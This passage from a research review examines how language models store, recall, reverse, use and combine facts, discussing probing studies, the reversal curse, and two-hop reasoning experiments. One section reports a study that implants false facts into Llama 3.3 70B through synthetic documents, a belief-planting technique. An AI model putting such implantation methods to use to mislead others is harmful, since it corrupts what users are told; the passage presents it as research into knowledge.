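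Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. The internal score gave the higher K in all three models. The relative difference averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe scored it above every wrong one. This limits the gain from sampling many answers and letting the probe choose, which improved accuracy by 12% in relative terms over the model's single most likely answer. Accuracy could have improved by a further 40% if the samples had included the right answers.

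These results support the main claim of knowledge profiling, that a wrong answer is weak evidence of a missing fact, and the model had no passage from which it could guess. But the probe receives the right answer and only has to judge it, which is closer to recognition than to recall. Elhelo and colleagues' work on question formats has shown that a model can often recognise a fact it cannot produce. The comparison also favours the probe somewhat, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions, while the external scores had no such training.

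Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge of this kind may be ordinary encoded knowledge that the model needs the right context to recall. If so, a suitable passage should lead the model to produce many of the answers that only the probe could identify. Testing the same facts with both the probe and such passages would show whether the two methods identify the same hidden knowledge.

### How thinking helps

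Thinking helps surprisingly often on WikiProfile, given that its questions need no chain of reasoning. In models trained to think before answering, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not recall directly. For facts the model had not encoded, the recovery rate was 5–15%, according to the post. The paper gives an upper end of 20%, which fits its detailed results better, since GPT-5-mini recovered about 19%.

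Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make answers more varied, so a correct one turns up more often by chance. It might let a model infer the answer from other facts, for example by reasoning that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Or it might help the model retrieve the stored fact itself.

Calderon and colleagues tested the first explanation, variety, by looking at how consistently a model answered each question. With more variety, a model should get more questions right at least once in eight attempts, but not more right nearly every time. Both numbers went up in the models trained to think, so variety cannot be the main reason. Three Gemma 3 models that were only prompted to reason step by step did fit the variety explanation, and became less consistent. GPT-4.1, also without special training,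 improved slightly on both measures. The benefit may therefore depend on training a model to think, although these model families also differ in many other ways.

The evidence for retrieval over inference is less direct. Thinking helps mainly with encoded facts, as we would expect if it mostly retrieves them. But a model that has not encoded a fact about an obscure band probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer it, so we would expect some of the same difference if thinking worked by inference. The best models also have very few unencoded facts, about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. Calderon and colleagues prefer the retrieval explanation mainly because it is simpler, since a model that already stores the answer to a one-step question doesn't need to derive it.

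Thinking could plausibly aid retrieval by letting the model write its own version of the passage. Before answering a question about Oasis's first gig, it can write down what it recalls of the band's early years in Manchester, and this text provides cues like those in the encoding test. Similarly, a model that had memorised Anya's biography should be able to recite it from her name onwards and reach "Meta Platforms" on the way. Calderon and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Zorik Gekhman and others (2026) that identifies two mechanisms. In one, related facts prime the answer, and in the other, the extra tokens simply give the model more computation.

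Thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. However, thinking uses more computation for every answer, and the model or its user must determine which questions need it. The model also fails to recall a few facts with thinking that it recalled without it.

### The reversal curse

For 40–50% of the facts that the strongest models fail to recall without thinking, they get only the reverse questions wrong. Lukas Berglund, Meg Tong and colleagues named this problem in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), which found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer questions that require "B is A". In one of their invented examples, a model that has learned that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time" can say what she directed, but not who directed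 the film.

The problem is specific to facts stored in the weights. Strong models can often give the reverse answer if the original statement is in the prompt, as Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. Researchers treat reversal as a case of latent learning, because training on the statement doesn't require the model to learn the reverse.

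Next-token prediction makes the failure unsurprising. When the training sentence begins with Daphne's name, training raises the first of these probabilities:

P(film title | Daphne's name, "is the director of")

P(Daphne's name | film title, "was directed by")

The reverse question needs the second, and nothing in the sentence trains the model to predict Daphne's name from the title.

### Word order or meaning?

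A model might also fail because it has not learned that "directed" and "was directed by" describe the same relation from opposite ends. Most tests of reversal change both the relation and the word order, so a failure could come from either. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on data about invented families.

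For most families, the training text included each relation in both directions, as in "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For the test families, it included only one direction, always in the order A, relation, B. If the training sentence is "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the son of A?" requires the model to treat "son" as the inverse of "father", but keeps the sentence's order, with A given and B as the answer. "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation as the sentence but reverses the order.

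The models did well on questions that needed the inverse relation, with peak accuracy above 95% in favourable settings, but much worse on questions that reversed the order. The gap was about the same for symmetric relations such as friendship, which have no inverse word to learn. For facts about people's jobs, which the text stated in both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that word order causes the failure.

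This is convincing for their models. However, they used template sentences and a few family relations, and did not test reversal in a model with ordinary pretraining. Such a model could have both problems if a relation is rare or its inverse has no common name.

### Making the source a prediction target

If the missing training signal is the prediction of Daphne from her film, supplying that signal should help. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that hide words and train the model to restore them. One used BERT-type models, which see the text on both sides of a gap. The other gave a next-token model (Gemma 3 4B in the tests with pretrained models) a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out, then trained it to predict the full sentence.

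The training data for all the models included many other facts in both directions, which gave evidence that the relations were reversible. Next-token training still gave close to 0% accuracy on reverse questions about facts that appeared in only one direction. On Berglund's invented celebrities, the BERT-type model reached 86.4% and the blanking method 45.0%. Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training without ever hiding the source entity, which comes first in the training sentence (Daphne, for example). Accuracy fell to 0% for both methods on all three datasets where they ran this test. Hiding the source was necessary, but it was not always enough for the BERT-type model. On the simplest dataset, that model succeeded reliably only when training sometimes hid the source and sometimes the target.

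*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, by Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), shows that the signal can be less direct. Their remedy adds sentences that carry no new information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", to facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". They prove that this works in a one-layer transformer with fixed attention, and a version with one couple illustrates the proof. The model then has four association strengths, which measure how strongly each name as input favours each name as output. Gradient descent in this model tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that favours simple patterns.

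Suppose the training sentence requires a strength of 1 from Alice to Bob, and let x be the strength from Bob to Alice. If the model has nothing else to learn, the smallest possible norm is 1 + |x|. This is lowest when x = 0, so the model cannot answer the reverse question. The identity sentences also require a strength of 1 from each name to itself. The norm is then about 2.24 if x = 0 and 2 if x = 1, so the simplest solution includes the reverse link.

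In a real model, Llama 3.2 1B, the plain identity sentences failed. Ma and colleagues then trained the model on six repetitions of the original fact, along with statements that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice and that the name of Bob is Bob. With 100 invented couples, the model named Bob's wife correctly about half the time, compared with almost never after training on the original facts alone. Accuracy was nearly 100% when one-token numbers replaced the names, but 10% for three-token names. The model also tended to learn a shortcut of copying the name in the question, answering "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife.

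This training makes Alice a prediction target, as Coda-Forno and colleagues would require, but the model never has to predict her name from Bob's. Their ablation cannot show whether that more specific signal is necessary, because it removed every case in which the model had to restore a hidden source. The identity sentences suggest that the signal is unnecessary, at least for short names. They are still far from a general remedy, because someone would have to write them for each fact.

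### One fact or two entries?

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether models that succeed in both directions have a single representation of each fact that they can use either way. They compared a model's internal states just before it gave the forward and the reverse answer. In both kinds of successful model, the two states for one fact were far apart. They also subtracted one state from the other and tested whether a linear probe could tell this difference from the difference between two separate facts. For the blanking method, the probe could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts. For the BERT-type model, the probe mostly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source.

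They conclude that training had added a second entry for the reverse direction. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because they measured distances for only 20 facts, at positions where the model was about to produce different words. States at such positions would probably differ even if they drew on a common store earlier. A linear probe would also miss a more complicated connection between them.

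Theory gives some independent support. Jeon and colleagues studied masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order and suffer much less from the reversal curse. The usual explanation is that training on "___ is B" teaches them to predict A from B. Jeon and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why they can also complete "B is ___", where B is on the other side of the blank. In a one-layer model, they write B's contribution to the score for A as

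α × Y(A, B)

where Y(A, B) is how strongly B supports A as the answer, and α is how much attention the blank pays to B. With the position encodings that most current models use, Y does not depend on where B stands. Training with B on the right therefore strengthens the same Y that the model needs when B is on the left, provided that it still attends to B. They prove that attention in the two arrangements is positively correlated on average, under idealised assumptions about the model's vectors.

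The two arrangements share the link from B to A. The link from A to B, which answers the forward question, is a separate quantity, Y(B, A). So even in this account of why diffusion models succeed, a fact consists of two links that training has to strengthen separately.

### Recognising what the model cannot recall

Calderon and colleagues interpret the reversal curse differently. When models had to produce the answer, reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the direct format and 74% in reverse. When the models could choose from four options, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one.

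The first half of that inference doesn't follow, because a multiple-choice question supplies the missing starting point. Suppose a model is asked which band Bobby Paterson formed, and Love and Money is one of the options. The model can go from the band to its bassist, the direction in which it learned the fact, and check whether the names match. It could succeed without any link from Paterson to the band. The account based on word order therefore predicts the good recognition and poor recall that Calderon and colleagues observed. If models instead failed to understand inverse relations, the options should not remove the difficulty.

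Word order also explains why thinking helps with reverse questions: the model can write down likely answers and test each one in the forward direction. In GPT-5, thinking reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 percentage points to 2. On this view, thinking should fail when the model cannot come up with the right answer to test, for instance because it is an obscure person with little connection to the clues in the question. This view also fits the modest size of GPT-5's gap without thinking, since web text states many facts in both orders, whereas the controlled experiments deliberately leave one out.

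Showing that a model holds the reverse association requires finding it before any candidate answer appears. If Calderon and colleagues are right, a probe should be able to read "Oasis" from the model's internal state after a question about which band first played at the Boardwalk, even when the model then gives a wrong answer. The probe in *Inside-Out* cannot test this, because its input includes the candidate answer along with the question. If the separate-entries account is right, a model fine-tuned only on sentences saying that Daphne Barrington directed some other film should change its answer about what she directed but still name her as the director of "A Journey Through Time".

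## Facts that can be recalled but are not used

A model uses a fact if its performance on a task other than recalling that fact depends on it. A right answer does not prove this, since a model could correctly say which of two people was born first from a rough impression of when each was famous, without using either birth date. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the fact or the skill to do the task. The referee test from the first section removes this ambiguity, because the tester confirms separately that the model has both.

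### Birth months and lucky majors

In a companion to the biography experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li ran a test of this kind on thousands of invented people. Their models had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person and could recall nearly every birth date and 98% of majors. They fine-tuned these models on questions that require a small operation on one fact, such as whether Anya was born in an even month, and tested them on people who had not appeared in the fine-tuning questions. They also gave each major a made-up "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, such as 28 for Communications and 99 for Music, and asked which of two people had the luckier major.

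Some models learned to answer directly. For others, half the training examples stated the relevant fact first, such as "October" before "Yes". The table shows accuracy on new people.

| Question | Guessing | Direct answer, 10,000 people in fine-tuning | Direct answer, 50,000 people | Fact written first, 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 75.9% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
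| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2% | 65.4% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| What is the major's luckiness modulo 5? | 20.0% | 23.6% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Whose major is luckier? | 50.5% | 52.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how much is it luckier? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The last column shows that the models could learn the operations and the luckiness scores. Once a model had written the fact down, nearly all its remaining errors came from writing the wrong one. With 10,000 people in fine-tuning, for example, it wrote the right birth month 91% of the time. If it always judged a correct month correctly and otherwise had a 50% chance, it would get

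0.91 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 95.5%

of the even-month questions right, and it got 94.2%.

The direct answers improved slowly. A dozen examples should be enough to sort 12 months into odd and even, but the models needed tens of thousands. Accuracy at comparing 100 majors was barely above chance even after 2.5 million examples in a larger experiment. Extra practice at recall did not help either. Models that Allen-Zhu and Li first fine-tuned to answer questions about people's majors scored 53.6% on the comparison, against 53.9% for models without that practice. Training on examples with the fact written out raised the accuracy of direct answers only to 55.0%.

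The models did well without writing anything first when the task only relabeled each answer, such as turning October into 10 or Communications into 28. They could therefore learn to go from Anya's name to 28, but not to compare that number with another person's score without writing anything first.

Models have similar trouble with some recall questions. The biographies always give dates in the order month, day, year, and a model that can produce Anya's full birth date may fail when asked only for the year. When every biography named the employer before the employer's city, models could give the employer and then the city, but did much worse when they had to give the city first. In both cases, the model seems to need the earlier detail already in the text before it can produce the later one.

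Allen-Zhu and Li also asked GPT-4 to compare the birth dates of people with Wikipedia biographies, 99% of which it could state correctly. When it didn't write the dates down first, it was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that the difference reflects the number of relevant examples in the training data. GPT-4 may also have relied on a rough sense of each person's era, which would help it compare people born decades apart but not a few years apart. Their latest tests of GPT-4 and Llama 3 were in May 2024. A model that thinks before it answers can write both dates down, so the result mainly applies to direct answers.

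### Which facts support new learning

Allen-Zhu and Li chose training text that made every fact easy to recall. The facts that models learn from ordinary text vary more in quality. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested which of these facts help a model learn something new. They call a fact active if it supports generalisation beyond its own recall, and inert if the model can recall it but it does not support such generalisation in a given task. Educators similarly speak of inert knowledge in students.

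Their method starts with a relation that the model has already learned, such as the continent of each place, and gives every answer a random new label. If Europe becomes "crab", the new relation links Paris to "crab". They fine-tune the model on sentences about an invented novel in which each place has an animal as its emblem. The sentences mention neither continents nor the rule behind the labels. The model sees each place and its animal 80 times, in four wordings, until it gets all of them right. They then use a fifth wording to ask about places that were not in the fine-tuning data, such as Munich. To do better than guessing, the model has to use something it had already learned about Munich.

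Mehri and Schütze compare three measures for each relation. Generalisation is how often the fine-tuned model gives the right animal the highest score for the new places. Recall is how often, for the places used in fine-tuning, the original model scores the right continent above the others after text such as "Paris is located in". What they call pre-linearity is how well a linear probe can read the continent from the original model's internal state at the end of the place's name.

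For the probe, they take the vector h at the last token of each name and reduce it to 16 numbers:

z_k = v_k · (h − μ) / σ_k, for k = 1 to 16

Here μ is the average vector across the places, v_k is the direction in which the vectors vary k-th most, and σ_k is the standard deviation along it. The probe scores each continent with a weighted sum of the 16 numbers plus a constant, and predicts the continent with the highest score. Mehri and Schütze train it on nine tenths of the fine-tuning places, test it on the remaining tenth, and repeat this until they have a prediction for every place. Pre-linearity is the accuracy of these predictions minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. With five answers that count equally, always giving the same one would be right 20% of the time, so a probe with 80% accuracy would have a pre-linearity of 0.6.

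Because the probe's input is only 16 numbers, a relation scores well only if its answers correspond to some of the main differences between the vectors. A linear classifier given the whole vector might predict the answers for some relations on which this probe fails. Pre-linearity therefore measures how prominent the information is as well as whether it is linearly readable.

The experiment covered 70 relations and 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, pre-linearity and generalisation correlated across relations at r = 0.87 to 0.92, while recall and generalisation correlated at only 0.63 to 0.74. After Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of fine-tuning subjects and how often the subjects appear in an open pretraining corpus, pre-linearity and generalisation still correlated at 0.70 to 0.82. Recall kept some predictive value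 of its own, correlating with generalisation at 0.40 to 0.58 after they controlled for pre-linearity. The labels made little difference. In the smallest model, replacing animals with words from 13 other categories gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.93.

### What the errors show

The new labels also make errors informative, because each wrong label corresponds to a wrong answer in the original relation. For example, answering "zebra" for Munich corresponds to placing Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 errors this way and looked for other predictions that gave the same wrong answer. When several predictions matched, each received an equal share of the credit. The probe's three highest-ranked answers received credit for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when each model's wrong answers were randomly shuffled among its errors. The original model's three highest-ranked answers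 received 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after the same shuffle.

The fine-tuned models therefore tended to make the same mistakes as the probe. This supports, for individual places rather than just whole relations, the view that fine-tuning builds on the structure the probe reads. However, nearly four fifths of the credit went to other explanations or to none.

### Why this is correlation and not intervention

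The high correlation is less surprising given that the probe and the fine-tuned model have almost the same problem to solve. The probe is trained on some places and then sorts others by continent. Its class names are arbitrary, so calling the classes "crab" and "zebra" would make no difference. The correlation means that fine-tuning a whole model generalises well on the relations where a very simple classifier, working from the model's vectors, also does.

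A model with perfect recall could in principle look up Munich's continent and then apply the rule that Europe means "crab". If fine-tuning taught models to do this, generalisation would depend mainly on recall, and the models would succeed even where the probe failed. The results suggest that models mostly don't learn to do this. The results also leave open whether a successful model uses the fact that Munich is in Europe or groups Munich with Paris because the two cities appear in similar texts.

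Mehri and Schütze measured how readable each relation already was, but did not change its readability to see whether generalisation changed too, so some other factor could explain both. For example, text about a city often gives clues to its continent, such as its language, climate and neighbours, but may give few clues to whether its population falls in one arbitrary band or the next. Relations with many such clues might be easier to read and to extend, even if readability has no effect on generalisation. The control for frequency does not rule this out, because it counts how often the subjects appear, not what the surrounding text reveals about them.

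During fine-tuning, researchers could remove the directions in the model's vectors that encode the continent. A control run would instead remove a comparable set of unrelated directions. If readability matters, only the first removal should greatly reduce generalisation. Researchers could also train models on invented people and vary how readable one attribute is while keeping recall equal. Shuffling the biographies made attributes more readable but also improved recall, so that experiment cannot separate the effect of readability from that of recall.

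The correlations compare whole relations, so they do not show which individual facts are active and which are inert. A fact may also support one task but not another. In the models trained on shuffled biographies, probes could recover nearly all majors from people's names, and the models learned to give the luckiness score for each major. Those facts would probably count as active under Mehri and Schütze's test, but the models could not use them for a direct comparison.

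### Missing or unused knowledge in patents

In more realistic tasks, researchers can rarely list every fact that a good answer requires, so they cannot first test whether the model recalls each one. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*, had the model write requests for the knowledge it needed. They showed it pairs of US patents with very similar texts and asked whether both patents in a pair described the same invention. The right answer was always no, because examiners had granted the patents as separate inventions.

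Llama 3.1 8B wrongly called about 70% of 5,000 patent pairs the same. Wu and colleagues then had it write six questions about each patent, three about basic concepts and three about topics such as the invention's purpose. They compared its judgments after it had only read the questions, after it had answered them without help, and after it had answered them using passages from computer science papers. If the model lacked the necessary knowledge, its own answers should help little and the papers should help a lot. If it had the knowledge but did not use it, its own answers should provide most of the benefit.

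The questions alone reduced errors a little, the model's own answers reduced them much more, and the papers added a smaller further improvement. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from knowledge the model had but did not use. They also found that the model's own answers covered much the same topics as those based on the papers, but averaged 38 words rather than 62.

The result fits the hypothesis, but the test has a serious weakness because every pair consists of different patents. Anything that makes the model more inclined to answer "different" therefore counts as better understanding. Two sets of questions and answers give the model more details that can differ between the patents, even if the answers are wrong. The models do have biases of this kind. Mistral 7B tended to say yes whether asked "are they the same?" or "are they different?", while Qwen 2.5 7B tended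 to say no. Mixing in pairs of differently worded descriptions of one invention would show whether the added text improves judgment or just makes the model answer "different" more often.

The model's answers also might not come from its weights. The patents are in its context, so it may answer a question about an invention's purpose by restating part of the text. In that case the exercise would help it read more carefully, not use stored knowledge. Wu and colleagues point out that about 86% of the retrieved papers came out before Llama 3.2 was released, but this does not show that those papers were in the training data, let alone that the model stored their contents.

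Another result does suggest that the 8-billion-parameter model was not using some of its basic knowledge. It made fewer errors with questions written by itself or by a one-billion-parameter model than with questions from much larger models. The smallest model more often wrote questions about what something is. The 8-billion-parameter model could presumably answer these, but it had not done so before judging the patents.

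### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also do very well on its original task but fail on a new one because it never learned the principle the new task requires. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence listed the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, and the model learned to predict the next positions. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error).

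Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict this force, on the assumption that a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics would need only a few examples. They first gave it the true forces for 1% of the positions in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on about 9,000 systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions for others. It had seen two of the true forces in each of these other systems, so it mainly had to account for changes in distance.

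The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a check, Vafa and colleagues repeated the procedure with a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. This recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the examples contained enough information and the search could find the right formula.

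The training data never stated the law, and the model could predict an orbit by continuing an ellipse, as Kepler did before Newton explained why planets move that way. The result is therefore not good evidence that the model knew the law but did not use it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that their model relied on separate rules of thumb for different tasks.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence that the law was missing from the model of Vafa and colleagues. That model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate token, so it started with no information that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues found that a linear readout of the coordinates from the model's token embeddings reached an R² of only about 0.86. This imprecision blurs the distances that the model would need to calculate forces.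 The model could still have represented positions non-linearly, and its accurate predictions show that it handled them well enough for its original task.

Liu and colleagues then trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the earlier positions so that small errors would not build up. Models that could attend to a long stretch of the orbit learned to fit ellipses. When the researchers restricted attention to the most recent positions, the models developed internal representations of Newtonian forces instead. The same kind of network can learn either description of an orbit, depending on how much of the orbit it can attend to, and which one it has learned can't be determined from accurate predictions alone.

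A smaller test in the study by Vafa and colleagues comes closer to a case of unused knowledge. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values without saying that these were forces. All three models must have read about Newton's law many times. The masses do not change within a system, so one known value is enough to work out the others. In the example prompt, the value is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ where r² is about 728, so where r² is about 657 it should be

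2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × 728 / 657 ≈ 3.22 × 10⁻⁵

Most of the predictions were still poor. The models may not have connected the unlabelled numbers with gravity, or they may have made that connection but made mistakes in a long list of calculations. Only the first would be a failure to use a stored fact, and a test with five solar systems per model is too small to show which happened.

### Planting a fact and looking for its effects

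The most direct way to test whether behaviour depends on a stored fact is to change the fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, and looked for their effects in other tasks. One of the false facts was that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. For each fact, they fine-tuned the model on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and textbooks, written as if the fact were true.

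Besides asking the model for the baking temperature, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot their ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Answers that did not clearly fit either one did not count.

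After fine-tuning on the documents, the model's answers mostly followed the implanted facts in all three kinds of task. The effect was weaker for blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity falls with the cube of distance. Slocum and colleagues also tried editing the model's weights directly. This often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact but did not carry over to related tasks. The result supports the distinction between recall and use, because an edit can make a model repeat a statement without affecting what it does on other tasks.

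Models trained on many kinds of document generalised better than models trained on paraphrases of one description, much as varied biographies had improved recall. But the variety also makes the result harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues generated the documents from a long description of a world in which the fact was true, including supporting arguments and possible consequences. Some documents may therefore have mentioned hotter bakeries or worn-out ovens, and the model could have recalled those statements without inferring anything from the temperature. A stricter test would search the documents for each consequence and use only questions whose answers don't appear in any of them.

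The tasks also let the model write at length. A recipe has to state the temperature, and an estimate of maintenance costs can mention it before drawing a conclusion. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could also use facts well when they could write them down. The two studies are therefore compatible. A well-established fact can influence many tasks in which the model can write it down, but a one-word answer that depends on the same fact may still be wrong.

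Even after such thorough training, whether a model uses a fact can depend on the task. The model with the false law of gravity applied it when solving physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model had presumably kept what it learned in pretraining, and the wording of the task affected which version of the law it used.

### Is an inert fact just a recall failure?

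One could argue that whenever a model fails to use a fact it has stored, it has failed to recall that fact during the task. Calderon and colleagues showed that recall depends on cues. A question about luckiness may be a poor cue for someone's major, and the problem disappears when the model writes the major down first. Elhelo and colleagues found that a model may be able to produce a fact in one question format but not in another.

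Much of this is probably right, but it uses a broader sense of recall than answering a plain question about a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li's models answered plain questions almost perfectly but still failed to compare majors, and more training on plain questions made no difference. If recall means having the fact available at the right moment in any task, every failure to use a fact could count as a recall failure, and plain questions would no longer be a good test of recall. It is more useful to distinguish failures to recall a fact from failures to use it, because different remedies work for them.

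Mehri and Schütze's results are weaker evidence for the distinction than their correlations suggest. They measured recall by having the model choose among the relation's answers, which is closer to recognition. A model gets credit for choosing "Europe" over the other continents even if it would have continued the sentence with "France" when free to use any word. If the measure captures recall poorly, some of the correlation that remains after controlling for it could still be due to recall. They also measured recall on the fine-tuning subjects, so the control does not establish that the model could recall the facts about the subjects it later got wrong.

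A better test would include only new subjects whose original answer the model produces freely in several wordings. If the model still assigned them the wrong animals in relations with low pre-linearity, poor recall could not explain its failure to use those facts. One could then add a sentence such as "Munich is in Europe" before each question about an emblem, in both fine-tuning and testing. If that restored generalisation, the model would have lacked access to the fact during the task. If it did not, the model would be failing to learn the new rule even when the prompt stated the fact.

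A model might recall a fact but lack access to it in another task, perhaps because it retrieves the fact only when the prompt states the relevant relation. In the account by Geva and colleagues, the model adds some of a subject's attributes to the vector for its name before the question's relation has any effect. Those attributes would be available to any task that mentions the subject. Other facts may emerge only once the prompt includes a phrase such as "is located in". The model would recall them when asked directly, but a question about an emblem would not bring them out, and a probe on the name would miss them. This would explain why readability from the name predicts generalisation better than recall does, though no one has yet traced through the model the facts that Mehri and Schütze tested.

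The failed comparisons of majors need a different explanation, because probes could read majors from people's names. Probing the model's state just before it answers which of two people's majors is luckier could help locate the problem. If the probe can read both majors there, the model has retrieved them but cannot compare them. Otherwise, they were lost somewhere between the names and the answer.

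## Combining facts learned in different documents

If a model is asked which of two people has the luckier major, it can look up both majors at once because the question includes both names. In a two-hop question, the second lookup depends on the result of the first. If the two facts come from different texts, the model also has to connect them without having seen them together.

Integration here means reaching a conclusion that no single training document states. Suppose one document states that Anya Briar Forger worked at Meta, and another, which does not mention her, states that Meta is headquartered in Menlo Park. A model that correctly answers where Anya's employer is headquartered has integrated the two facts, unless a third document already connected them. The biography experiment could not test this, because each biography gave both the employer and its headquarters city.

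### Two lookups in one pass

A two-hop question applies one relation to the result of another:

headquarters(employer(Anya)) = headquarters(Meta) = Menlo Park

A model might be given the prompt "The company that Anya Briar Forger worked for has its headquarters in" and have to name the city immediately. If recall works as Geva and colleagues described, attention at a later word, such as "for", extracts the employer, Meta, from the vector for "Forger". Higher layers then have to treat Meta as a new subject and supply its attributes before attention at the end of the prompt can extract the city.

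Treating Meta as a new subject is difficult because the prompt doesn't name it. When a prompt names Meta, the early layers add its attributes while they process the name. Here the model represents Meta only partway up the network. The early layers can't use that representation, because each token passes through every layer once and a layer can read only what lower layers have produced. The fact about Meta's headquarters must therefore also be available in higher layers, in a form that an internal representation of Meta can trigger without the word.

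If the model can first write "Anya worked for Meta", most of this difficulty disappears. "Meta" is now a token in the text and passes through every layer, starting with the first, as it did whenever the company appeared in the training data. The model then only has to recall two facts, one after the other.

Press, Zhang and colleagues called the shortfall on such questions the compositionality gap. One way to compute it is

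gap = (both single answers right, combined answer wrong) / (both single answers right)

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured how often models fail a two-step question despite answering each step correctly on its own. They used four tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author from the title. For Llama 3 models, this gap fell from 72% at one billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion. It was 49% for GPT-4o but 18% for o4-mini, which generates reasoning before it answers.

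### Signs of the bridge entity inside a model

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters perform two lookups. The study used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. It calculated how strongly the model's internal state at the end of the song title favoured the first token of his name. This score was higher for "Superstition" than for another song, such as "Thriller", in about 70% of cases, against 50% by chance.

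The researchers then altered the model's internal state to favour Stevie Wonder more strongly. In 60% of cases, this moved its predictions closer to those it makes when the prompt names him. This effect and the earlier one, which appeared in 70% of cases, occurred together about 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. Two unrelated effects with these rates would occur together 42% of the time, so the average provides little evidence that they belong to one process. However, results varied widely between types of prompt, and up to 23% of the types showed both effects in more than 80% of cases.

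Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues similarly found in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) that models often identified the bridge entity but their later layers did not use it.

### Invented facts

Studies that use real people and songs cannot rule out that a training document already gave the answer. For example, a page about "Superstition" might mention Stevie Wonder's mother. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this by inventing 693 sets of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on all the single facts, each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the two-hop question, with and without the steps written out, to teach the models to chain facts. They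 then tested the models on two-hop questions about the other 243 sets.

All four models recalled the single facts, and they did well on new two-hop questions when they wrote down the bridge entity first. Without that step, accuracy stayed at chance. The two open models gave the right city no higher probability on average than a city from another question, so they had not made even partial progress.

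In the same study, Llama 3 8B did answer some two-hop questions directly if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if the prompt contained them among ten unrelated sets of facts. It also succeeded when only the first fact was invented and it could have learned the second in pretraining. For example, fine-tuning taught it that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and it then had to answer a question about that language, such as who created it.

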